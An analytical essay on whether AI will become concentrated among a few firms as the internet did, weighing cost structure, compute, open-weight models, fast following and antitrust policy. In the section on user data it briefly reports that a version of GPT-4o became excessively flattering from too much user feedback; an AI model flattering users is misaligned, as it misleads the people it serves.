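# What the internet's consolidation can tell us about concentration of power in AI

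## What the comparison with the internet claims

On the internet, an open network that was cheap to enter, a few firms came to hold most of the business. In debates about who will control artificial intelligence (AI), this history is called the internet precedent. Lawyers, economists and campaigners cite it as evidence about AI, but they draw opposite forecasts about concentration from it. Concentration means that a small number of actors hold most of a market, a resource or a power. A claim about concentration should specify what is concentrated, because an industry can have few sellers in one part and many in another.

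### From open protocols to a few large firms

The internet connects separately run networks through protocols, which are published rules for exchanging data that anyone may use without permission. It began as a US government project, and the public began using it in the 1990s with the arrival of the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that Tim Berners-Lee invented in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. On 30 April 1993 CERN put the web's server software, a basic browser and a library of code into the public domain, so anyone could run a web server. By late 1993, according to CERN's timeline, there were over 500 known web servers and the web accounted for 1% of internet traffic.

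Starting a business selling internet access was also cheap. Thomas Downes and Shane Greenstein mapped over 40,000 local dial-in numbers that American access providers offered in 1997 and 1998, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2000). The numbers came from thousands of firms, most of them small and scattered across the country.

*The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) dates the end of that market to the mid-2000s, by which time the dot-com crash and a series of federal decisions had left a few large companies dominating access. Khoo opposes the big technology firms, but the outline of events does not depend on that view. MySpace, Friendster and others competed in social networking before Facebook outgrew them. Google bought DoubleClick, then the largest company in advertising technology, in 2007. An opinion column, The Journal's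 *Could an AI agent work for you* (2026), says that Google became the gatekeeper for information, Facebook the owner of online relationships, and Amazon the default shop. This slightly overstates Facebook's position, because, as *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out, TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube exist alongside it.

In *Consolidation, Centralisation, and the Internet Architecture*, Arkko explains how closed services came to be built on an open network. He once chaired the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols. The shared network was powerful enough that anyone could build almost any application on it without special support from anyone else, so developers had little need to make their applications work with rival ones. Email follows an older pattern, in which an account on any server can reach an account on any other,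 but social networks were closed, and members of one could not reach members of another. Even email drifted towards a few large providers, partly because spam filters tend to recognise only the biggest senders as legitimate.

### One measurement, and what it counted

Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues (2010) measured part of this change in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*. They collected statistics from 3,095 routers at 110 network operators between July 2007 and July 2009, and estimated that these routers carried more than a quarter of all traffic between networks. For each day, they calculated the share of each operator's traffic that involved a given network, then averaged across operators, giving more weight to those with more routers. In July 2007, the top 150 networks originated 30% of the traffic. Two years later, the top 150 of roughly 30,000 networks originated more than half.

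Google's share rose from slightly over 1% to more than 5% in the same period. Much of that gain came from Google moving YouTube's traffic onto its own network after buying the company, so its share could have risen even if viewers hadn't changed their habits.

The sample leaned towards large operators in North America and Europe, and because the operators were anonymous, outsiders could not check how representative they were. The routers also missed traffic that stayed inside a single network, including most of what Akamai, a large delivery company, served from machines installed at access providers, so the study probably understates the size of the big sources. More fundamentally, the study measured the volume of data and not customers, transactions or profits, as Labovitz (2009) warned in an early presentation. A video site therefore counts for far more than a mail service with as many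 users, and a hosting company's traffic is mostly its customers' material. The study is good evidence that traffic quickly became concentrated among fewer sources, but it has no baseline from the 1990s, and its percentages are not market shares.

Later work looked at hosting, the business of keeping other people's sites online. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) matched the domains under 19 top-level endings (such as ".com") to their hosting companies and reports rising centralisation between 2017 and 2021. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) reports that more than 75% of the 10,000 most popular domains relied on one organisation for all their name servers, the machines that turn a site's name into a network address. The 75% figure shows how common it is for a site to depend on a single supplier, but not how few suppliers there are.

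Spending is closer to what an economist would call market share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure (rented computing) in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their share was 67% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the same firm's data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

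### The layers of the AI industry

Analysts divide the AI industry into layers of a supply chain, each serving the one above. Lina Khan went through these layers with the economist Paul Krugman in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026). She led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator, under President Biden. The first layer is chips. Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The AI Now Institute, a research group, considers both firms dominant. The next layer is data centres and cloud, where companies install those chips by the thousand and rent out their running time. People in the field call the chips and the running time together "compute".

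Models form the third layer. A model is a trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Applications, the layer above, are the products people use for tasks such as coding, legal research and customer service. Most application companies do not train a large model but pay for access to someone else's. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) observe in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell this access while building and buying applications that compete with their customers'.

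Some disagreements about monopoly in AI shrink once each side specifies which layer of the supply chain it means. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), call parts of the supply chain monopolistic or oligopolistic, meaning that one or a few sellers control the market. Goldstein and Salib reject the charge of monopoly, but their argument covers only general-purpose models and excludes chips and cloud computing, so both positions could be right.

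But the layers affect one another. Khan's lesson from Web 2.0, the era of the social platforms, is that a monopoly at one layer can distort the others unless rules require equal access on equal terms. A firm that expands across layers can also add competition. Goldstein and Salib cite Google, whose own AI chips challenge Nvidia. The cloud layer that AI companies depend on is largely the hosting business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already led, so AI partly continues the internet's consolidation and is only partly a new case to test the precedent on.

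### Terms for cost and demand

A firm's fixed cost is what it must spend before it serves anyone, and its marginal cost is what it spends to provide each additional unit. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was a fixed cost of over $100 million, while the marginal cost of answering one more question with it was very small.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way of splitting the total between two firms. Goldstein and Salib's example is a factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would push the price down to the marginal cost of a ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory, so hardly anyone would build a second one. A high fixed cost is not enough to make a market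 a natural monopoly. If demand outgrows the first factory, a newcomer may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the incumbent. Airlines and power plants looked like natural monopolies because of their cost structure, but turned out not to be.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The more people join Facebook, for example, the more people each member can reach. The effect can also work in reverse, as it did when MySpace's users left for Facebook. Writers on AI often stretch the term to cover a different loop, in which more users supply more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Users in that loop benefit from one another only through the model's training, so the benefit disappears if user data stop mattering much for training.

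Switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. Customers bear a related burden when a supplier changes a product they depend on. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations after OpenAI changed the connections they used to access GPT-3.5.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run, even if the data and code stay private. One example is V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 also illustrates fast following, which means matching a leader's capability some months later at much lower cost. It appeared in late 2024 and performed far better than GPT-4. DeepSeek says V3 cost just over $5 million to train, excluding the research behind it.

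### Market share and political power

Market share is a firm's portion of sales or users. Political power is the ability to shape what governments and citizens do. People cite the internet's consolidation as a warning about both, but the claim that market share leads to political power needs its own support.

The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* contrasts two scenes. In January 2011, a protester in Cairo's Tahrir Square held up a sign praising Facebook as a weapon against injustice. In January 2025, Facebook's founder sat ahead of the cabinet nominees at an American president's inauguration. Facebook was already a centralised platform under one owner in 2011, so centralisation alone cannot explain the change. The essay argues that as the value of chokepoints becomes clear, they attract governments and political movements. That is plausible, but it makes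 political power a later and less certain consequence of commercial control.

Power also does not require a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin margins but are still "immensely powerful." Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and great harm, in which human-level AI both radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A society could suffer either of these harms without the other.

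### The inference, step by step

Written out as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. The internet began with open protocols, cheap entry and many competing firms.
2. Within about two decades a few firms held most of search, social networking, online retail and hosting.
3. Economic forces did most of the work: costs that fall with scale, network effects and switching costs, helped along by mergers that regulators allowed.
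4. The same forces act on AI at least as strongly, and nothing of similar weight pushes the other way.
5. So AI will probably end up in the hands of a few firms as well.

The first two premises are historical, and disputes about them are mostly about measurement. The third is a causal claim. Arkko emphasizes economics and network architecture, whereas Khoo blames bad policy and the self-interested people who pushed for it. If Khoo is right, the precedent is a weaker guide to AI, because different policy could have produced a different internet. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which applies the comparison to AI.

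Those who expect AI to follow the same path accept all four. Khan made the case as FTC chair in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, writing that the earlier technologies "ended up concentrating enormous private power over key services". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence* quotes that line in order to object to it. Khan also warned that AI's growth could benefit only a handful of powerful actors, Fortune (2023) reported. The consultancy Fideres makes the broader claim that almost every dominant platform today emerged from a market that began with many competing entrants and ended with one or two. That claim has a selection problem, because anyone who starts from the dominant platforms will find consolidation each time and miss the markets that stayed fragmented.

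A second group expects AI to concentrate further than the internet did. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, argues that the internet's open protocols survived underneath the platforms and gave people a way to leave them, whereas the most powerful AI systems rest on proprietary data, specialised compute and expert control, and offer no such exit. On this view, a few firms were able to capture an open network, so a closed technology is far less likely to escape capture. Brookings adds that AI is developing while digital market power is already highly concentrated.

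This reasoning works only if openness slowed concentration down. Arkko's account suggests that the internet's open lower layers made it easier for the applications built on them to be closed. In the Brookings account, too, openness helped the eventual winners, because platforms used it to grow and then denied it to others. On either view, starting closed does not by itself imply a worse outcome. Komaitis also concludes that the probability of AI on balance enabling democracy is "effectively zero", but one historical case cannot support such an estimate.

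Goldstein and Salib deny the fourth premise. They think fast followers keep turning frontier models into commodities, and that progress now depends less on user data than on the practice environments engineers build for models. They expect the market for models to stay competitive but make no such forecast for the layers below it.

A fourth view is that the internet is the wrong comparison and another industry is a better guide. Those who argue that AI is a natural monopoly compare it to railways, which were very expensive to build and cheap to run. Goldstein and Salib reply that if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, as they say the cost of training a model of given quality does, a rival could have followed the first line within a few years for a fraction of the price. This disagreement is over the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to forecast a new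 one, and choosing railways does not settle whether to forecast monopoly or competition.

Four differences between the internet and AI are in dispute:

- Capital. A website in the 1990s cost next to nothing to launch and a frontier model costs a fortune, but people disagree about how many rivals that keeps out, and for how long.
- Whether AI is a medium or a capability. The internet carries what people write, sell and say, while an AI system can do some of the work itself.
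- Open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, much as anyone could use the web's protocols. It is unclear whether the download disperses control when the compute to run it belongs to someone else.
- The state. Carvalho counts importance to national security among AI's distinctive features, and governments might use that importance to break up private control, to protect it or to take it over.

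## The case that AI will consolidate as the internet did, or further

Most people who expect AI to consolidate like the internet argue first that the internet's dominant companies own much of what anyone needs to build or sell AI, and can use that position again. Some also claim that communications industries become closed as they mature, or that the costs of AI favour a few suppliers, whoever they turn out to be.

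### Who controls the inputs

In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, Khan (2023) traced the dominance of the Web 2.0 companies to two practices. They made money from free services by collecting personal data, and they bought or locked out companies that threatened them. In AI, she saw a few powerful businesses controlling the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups rely on. Those businesses could shut out rivals further down the supply chain, or sell to them on worse terms. This argument requires only that AI companies have to buy from firms that already have market power, not that AI itself tends toward monopoly.

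Khan told Krugman in July 2026 that she doubts Microsoft, Amazon and Google have the right incentives to make models efficient, because they rent out computing time and earn more when models use a lot of it. Their investments in AI developers, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI, may also give them a say in decisions that affect competition. Most people reach AI through software or devices that Microsoft, Apple or Google controls. She said Google has already raised its share of some AI markets by promoting its AI services through its Chrome browser and search engine.

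The point about distribution seems to me the strongest, because it doesn't depend on whose model is best. The point about efficiency is weaker. A cloud company that also sells its own AI products pays for the computing they use, so it has a reason to cut that cost. Efficient models can also come from outside the cloud companies, as DeepSeek's did. Khan takes DeepSeek as a warning about leaving innovation to the American giants, but it is also an example of an outsider entering the market. She now expects "some new openings" for competition, partly because other companies can build on open models. She is more hopeful about the model layer than she was in her 2023 essay, although she still worries about the layers beneath it.

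Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, under President Obama, made a similar case in January 2026. In an address to a European Parliament event, which Brookings published, he said that the platforms had used openness as a ladder and then pulled it up behind them. Open standards let them launch products without asking anyone, and open access to broadband let those products reach customers. He expects them to pull the ladder up again in AI, at three chokepoints:

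- Data. Owners can keep newcomers out with proprietary formats and exclusive licences.
- Compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud, and the consultancy McKinsey estimates that spending on AI data centres could pass $5 trillion by 2030. Wheeler asks whether that money is improving AI or building "the ultimate bottleneck".
- Models. Applications use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program call on another. The model's owner decides what the API allows, and so what anyone can build with it.

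On the third chokepoint, Wheeler cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much per unit of usage (96/80 against 4/20). Wheeler attributes this to lock-in, but customers might also pay more because closed models do better on the hardest work or come with support, and we can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right. The percentages also combine all closed models, whose makers compete with one another, so a market could be 96% closed and still have many sellers.

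### Earlier industries that closed

Khan and Wheeler reason mainly from the platforms. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, claims to have found a pattern in several industries, including telephony, broadcasting and film. He set it out in his 2010 book *The Master Switch*, and calls it the Cycle. (He returned to the tech platforms in *The Age of Extraction* in 2025.)

*Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, 2011), a critical review of Tim Wu's *The Master Switch*, describes the steps of what Wu calls the Cycle. A new technology arrives amid utopian hopes. Consumers then tire of its poor quality or reliability, and incumbents worry about the revenue it threatens. This gives a mogul the chance to take over and run the industry in an orderly way, often with the federal government's help. A golden age follows, but "a single corporation or cartel" now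 controls what began as a freely accessible channel. Eventually a new invention starts the Cycle again.

Wu's publisher, Penguin Random House, presents the internet's future as the main question of his book. The platforms have grown a great deal since 2010, which supports his argument, though the result was several large firms rather than one in control.

According to The American Prospect (2019), a liberal magazine, Western Union gained its telegraph monopoly between the 1840s and the 1860s, AT&T took over the telephone between the mid-1890s and the 1910s, and NBC and CBS came to dominate radio during the 1920s. By these dates, an industry takes about seven to twenty years to consolidate. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI would consolidate between about 2029 and the early 2040s, so the number of AI companies competing in 2026 is consistent with the pattern.

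Those dates oversimplify the telephone case, because the monopoly was partly a product of law and not only of the way the industry matured. After Bell's first patents expired in 1894, independent companies could enter cheaply, and by 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. In 1913, when AT&T, Bell's parent company, settled with the government in the Kingsbury Commitment, the independents still held 45% of the market. Decherney and colleagues also show that Bell's purchases of independents dropped sharply after the settlement. Wu himself writes that the final blow to competition came from an act of Congress in 1921.

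Not all the independents favored openness, either. Farmers' cooperatives wanted cheap service for their areas, but the larger companies, backed by bankers and merchants, fought rules that would have made them connect to rivals and hoped to become the next monopolist. Decherney and colleagues conclude that the Cycle is only one of many possible cycles. I think they are right, so a forecaster would need to know which cycle AI is in.

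In Wu's pattern, closed industries also reopen. The pattern therefore fits both the prediction that AI will become a closed industry and the prediction that AI will break open the platforms' markets.

### Why rivals can copy the technology and still lose

Even if anyone can learn how to build a model, a few firms could still end up with the market. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain why in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), using a framework that David Teece published in 1986. In Teece's framework, who profits from an invention depends on two things. The first is appropriability, which is how well the inventor can stop others from using the knowledge. The second is control of complementary assets, the things needed to get the invention to paying customers, such as factories, distribution, a brand or skill in dealing with regulators. When knowledge spreads easily but complementary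 assets are scarce, the owners of those assets make the profit.

The patents on synthetic insulin's formulation expired over two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution. Google's search engine and Amazon's store also ran on technology that competitors understood.

Much of the knowledge behind AI is already public, and patents protect little of it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Developers can keep a model's parameters secret, and people learn some of the skill of training models by doing it, so pioneers have some protection for now. But engineers change jobs, and Azoulay and colleagues don't expect secrecy to keep newcomers out for long.

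They treat the leak of Meta's Llama model as a natural experiment. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the model's parameters online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That fits the theory, because the leak spread the knowledge but not the other assets. It doesn't prove the theory, though, since the closed models may have been better.

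Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets in AI:

- the computing needed for training
- the capacity to run a model for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability
- large amounts of data that aren't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

These barriers seem to me very unequal. Computing power is the strongest. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Benchmarks are a weak barrier, because outside researchers can write their own. The economists themselves think it is too early to say whether user feedback gives the biggest firms a lasting advantage.

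They forecast that a few firms will control the most general models while newcomers build applications on top of them, much as developers make apps for smartphones that run Apple's or Google's operating system. They add that new methods could make some of the assets less valuable, for example by letting a small team adapt a large model without retraining all of it, and that the assets that end up mattering may not exist yet. In the latter case they still expect a few firms to dominate, but these could include companies that did not exist when they wrote. Their forecast of concentration is therefore not a forecast that today's largest firms will win.

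Azoulay and colleagues see one main way to avoid consolidation, in which a "rogue" technology giant gives its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but they were cautious because Google's Android, which was nominally open source, made smartphones cheaper without leading to many new phone operating systems. The open model that most unsettled the American companies came instead from DeepSeek, which was not one of the giants.

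### The claim that AI is a natural monopoly

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman go further, arguing that the cost and technology of AI itself give machine learning characteristics of a natural monopoly, even on a narrow economic definition. Their first reason is that training has a high fixed cost, so it would be wasteful for many firms to train similar models.

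Their second reason is the feedback loop between users and data. The first application on the market starts collecting data from real customers before any rival can, and rivals may never be able to catch up. For these two reasons, they expect only one or a few large models in many fields, such as text or images.

"One or a few" could mean a monopoly or an oligopoly, which are different markets. If four firms can each earn back the cost of training, the market is an oligopoly, and they may compete hard. The paper's examples of models date from 2023 and 2024, and the market for text models hasn't narrowed to a single supplier since then. In July 2026 Krugman described customers who thought they were spending too much and were turning to Chinese models. Goldstein and Salib reject the claim that general-purpose models are a natural monopoly.

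The case is stronger for cloud computing, where it doesn't depend on the loop. Data centres are expensive to build. Customers who want to leave may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay fees to take their data out, and some businesses have said they wouldn't move even for a 20% discount. Developers also write software for the most popular cloud, which attracts more customers to it.

Narechania and Sitaraman add that open models don't solve this part of the problem. A start-up can download a model for free and still need to rent computing from one of three companies, each of which may sell a competing application. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all designed their own chips, which could loosen Nvidia's hold on the market. But if each chip supplier also runs a cloud, a newcomer may have to enter both businesses at once, so entry could get harder even as the number of chip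 designers grows.

### The argument that AI will concentrate further

All of this supports a forecast that AI will end up roughly as concentrated as the internet. Komaitis expects worse, writing that a centralised system has "virtually no chance" of resisting capture when the open internet failed to.

This is an argument from a harder case to an easier one, and writing it out shows what it needs. Let p be the pressure towards capture on the internet, meaning everything that pushed it into a few hands, and let r be its resistance. Capture happens when pressure exceeds resistance, so p > r. Let p′ and r′ be the same quantities for AI. If AI has less resistance (r′ < r) and at least as much pressure (p′ ≥ p), then

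p′ ≥ p > r > r′

and a few actors will capture AI too. The logic is fine. The trouble is that both conditions need evidence, and Komaitis mostly takes them for granted.

AI needs far more capital than a website did, and it is developing alongside companies that are already rich and dominant. Both add pressure to consolidate, which raises p′. But network effects drove much of the internet's consolidation. The American Prospect explains that as a network grows, being left out of it becomes a greater disadvantage, which gives its owner power. A chatbot doesn't become more useful to someone because their friends use it, so this force should be weaker for models. In cloud computing, the same three firms face much the same economics as before, so it seems safe to assume that p′ ≥ p there, but I don't think anyone has shown this for models.

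The condition on resistance depends on the assumption that openness slowed capture, and a good example supports that assumption. In the 1980s and early 1990s, CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy ran closed online networks that looked set to dominate. The internet prevailed over them, partly because its open design let people build on it without permission. But this example also weakens Komaitis's conclusion, because the closed systems lost.

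Azoulay and colleagues find only a weak relationship between technical openness and competition across the history of technology. Drug companies guard their discoveries with patents and secrecy, yet several often sell competing drugs of the same class. If openness does little, r′ may be no lower than r. And if Wheeler is right that the platforms used openness to grow, openness may have added to the pressure as well as the resistance.

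Komaitis treats "closed" and "capital-intensive" as parts of one condition, but an expensive model can have parameters that anyone may download. Komaitis grants that open-source models and models that run on a user's own machine can give people more control, but calls them exceptions to the norm. How low r′ is depends on how common those exceptions become.

The other term is "capture". His conclusion is about democracy, because he fears that systems built to predict and steer people will wear down their ability to think for themselves and to dissent. He would have the same worry if ten fiercely competing companies sold such systems, so his argument doesn't support the forecasts about market shares that people cite him for. I think it does support the smaller point that the existence of some open AI models doesn't guarantee AI will avoid concentration, since the internet's openness didn't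 prevent it.

### A forecast that depends on policy

Khan belongs to this camp, but she wrote that the path of Web 2.0 "was not inevitable" and that policy choices shaped it. The American Prospect describes some of those choices. From the 1980s, American authorities relaxed antitrust enforcement and judged dominant firms largely by whether consumer prices went up, which is a poor test for companies that charge consumers nothing. They let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. The main exception was the government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s, which was settled in 2002. In the magazine's judgement, the case probably stopped Microsoft from destroying Google when it was new.

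If this is right, the internet's history supports only the forecast that AI will consolidate if governments treat it as they treated the platforms. Most of the writers cited in this section would accept that. Wheeler says AI concentrates power "unless we choose otherwise", Azoulay and colleagues describe an industry "left to its own devices", and Narechania and Sitaraman write about an unregulated oligopoly. Komaitis leaves the least room for policy to change the outcome.

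The law may matter less than this condition suggests, however. The American Prospect also says the platform monopolies should have surprised nobody, given what happened to the telegraph, the telephone and radio. Both claims can be true if network economics pushes industries towards concentration and the law determines how far they go. But the more industries concentrated under different laws, the less the laws of the 1990s and 2000s can explain the internet's consolidation.

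Khan's evidence that policy can open a market comes from IBM and AT&T. In *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, Bove (2023) recounts that the government sued IBM in 1969, when the company had 70% of the computer market, in a case that lasted 13 years. Under that pressure, IBM began selling its software separately from its machines, which some commentators credit with shaping the modern software industry. Bove also cites a study that attributes a 19% rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990 to the breakup of AT&T. Patents measure invention better than they measure competition, so the IBM case is more relevant. It suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour without a verdict.

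But thirteen years is a long time in AI, and Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust suits will be too slow and piecemeal. They want rules in place beforehand. Governments could bar a company from owning businesses at certain neighbouring layers, require it to serve all customers on equal terms, make rival systems work together, or offer publicly owned computing.

Policy can also increase concentration. Khan told Krugman that the largest companies might use their access to the White House to obtain rules that favour them. Well-meant rules can have a similar effect. Azoulay and colleagues point out that concentration among web service providers increased after the European Union introduced its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and they think strict safety requirements could likewise strengthen the leading AI firms. An unconditional forecast therefore requires predicting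 politics too. Azoulay and colleagues expect strong political opposition to any determined attempt to break up or share key assets.

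## The case that AI will stay more competitive than the internet

Most people who expect AI to stay competitive accept that a few companies own the chips and data centres, but doubt that any company can keep its lead in models. They argue that rivals can match the leader quickly and cheaply, and that models lack the network effects that helped social platforms.

### The Google memo

Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, made an early version of this case in a memo he circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in May, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and noted that they disagreed with it. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI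 had one, and that open-source developers were overtaking both.

Sernau's evidence was what people did with Meta's Llama model after it leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, volunteers and university groups had trained it to follow instructions and shrunk it to run on a MacBook. Sernau credited much of this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to a model instead of adjusting all its parameters. For a table of d × d parameters, a full correction has d² numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two smaller tables, d × r and r × d, which together hold 2dr numbers. With d = 4,000 and r = 4, LoRA learns 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

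Training Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, cost $100, and in more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference. But the $100 covered only adapting an existing model, which Meta had already paid to train. Sernau's claim that the barrier to entry had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" was also about modifying a large model, which is much easier than making one.

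His more specific predictions have mostly failed. He expected small models, which developers could revise quickly, to beat giant ones, and he called Meta the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its design for free. By the second quarter of 2026, a cutting-edge model cost several billion dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Only five companies had been able to spend that much. Meta was one of them, but it had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

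Sernau also predicted that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Customers have paid a great deal for closed models, which took about 96% of revenue in the figures Wheeler cited. That doesn't quite refute him, because buyers may not have thought the free models were comparable. He was right that secrecy would be a weak defence, since researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors. But the open models that came to worry the leading companies came from companies such as DeepSeek, which could afford to train large models.

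### A large cost in a larger market

Goldstein and Salib make a more careful case that doesn't depend on volunteers. They begin with the current market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model within two or three years. In 2017 the obvious candidate for an AI monopoly was Google, which had just invented the transformer and had plenty of money and computing power, but two start-ups overtook it.

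Prices have fallen too. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it charged $10 for the model to read a million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill. In August it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. That is an eightfold drop in about four months. Goldstein and Salib say it took about eight, but they date o3 to January.

Falling prices alone are weak evidence of competition, because a monopolist will usually cut prices too when its costs fall. Price cuts made to win customers from rivals are stronger evidence. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% for this reason, and that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, and many start-ups benefit from cheap models. His figures also cover a short period and count tokens, so they don't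 show whether revenue moved in the same way.

Goldstein and Salib then compare the cost of training a model with the size of the market it opens. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on inference (running the model for its users), and takes in over $10 billion. That leaves over $5 billion after inference. If competition didn't lower prices, this would pay for five such training runs, so the market has room for more than one firm.

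These figures are rough, as the essay acknowledges. The $1 billion is speculation about GPT-5, the inference estimate is based on a news report from July 2024, and the revenue is what was expected for 2025. Costs have also changed since then. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, cites a report by The Information that Anthropic expects to pay its cloud providers $100 billion for training and $80 billion for inference by 2029. Under those reported plans, training would cost a quarter more than inference, whereas in Goldstein and Salib's example it costs a fifth as much.

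Revenue has also grown. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, so higher training costs don't necessarily mean fewer firms. But we can no longer assume that training is a small part of a firm's costs.

Goldstein and Salib say in a footnote that AI companies' losses probably come from heavy spending on research and growth, not from earlier models failing to pay for themselves. This may be true, but a company that stops paying for research won't stay at the frontier for long. Evans's slides, *AI eats the world* (2026), put the interval between frontier models at six to nine months. At that pace, developing the next model is a recurring cost of staying in business, and any estimate of how many firms the market can support should include it.

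### Why following is cheaper than leading

Fast following is the most important part of Goldstein and Salib's argument, because it would let competitors enter the market even if most of them could no longer afford to develop frontier models. They give two reasons why fast following is cheap.

The first is that methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, then matching a model that cost C₀ to train will cost, after t months,

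C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

At this rate, training an equally good model costs an eighth of the original amount after two years, but still 59% after six months. So better methods alone don't support the essay's claim that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later.

The second reason is that capability grows slowly with compute. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text follows a power law,

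error = k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, and k and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.05. Halving the error would then take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. A follower that spends a tenth of what the leader spends ends up with an error only 12% higher. This would remain true even if methods stopped improving, and it explains how a much poorer company can come close.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. By the training costs they give, it cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-4, and it came out closer to two years later, though they say a tenth and one year. Costs that halve every eight months would fall about sixfold in that time, so DeepSeek beat the trend if the two models' training costs are comparable. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure excludes research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI has research costs too, and that anyone can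 now build a model of V3's quality for the same price because DeepSeek has done the research.

The power law doesn't show how much customers will pay for the last 12%. A slightly worse model may be fine for summarising a meeting but useless for finding a fault in a large program. Goldstein and Salib allow for this, saying that the leader can charge monopoly prices for tasks that its model can do and no open model can, but only until the followers catch up. If the leader has a better model ready by then, it can do the same with a new set of tasks. A run of short monopolies could be very profitable, particularly if the same company keeps winning them.

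Followers may also depend on the leaders' work. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans puts Chinese developers about six months behind the frontier and says they rely heavily on other people's work. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If leaders or governments stopped it, keeping up could become slower and more expensive, although this would not change the power law. The measured gap between open models and the frontier varies with the test.

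### User data and the value of a lead

Narechania and Sitaraman worry that early users give the first companies data that later entrants can't match. Goldstein and Salib answer that user data no longer matter much for improving models. Until late 2024, developers made progress mainly by training models to predict ever more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying to solve problems. In mathematics, for example, a model attempts a hard question many times, and training then strengthens the parameters that produced the correct answers, which makes similar reasoning more likely.

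The scarce inputs to this process are good problems, software environments where the model can work on them, and reliable ways to check the results. Engineers can build all of these without any users. Goldstein and Salib add that too much user feedback can do harm, citing a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became excessively flattering.

Their contrast with social media is sound, although the possible connections on a social network grow with the square of the number of users, not exponentially as they write. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so each new user adds more possible connections than the last. By contrast, they expect the benefit from one more person's chat logs to shrink as the logs accumulate.

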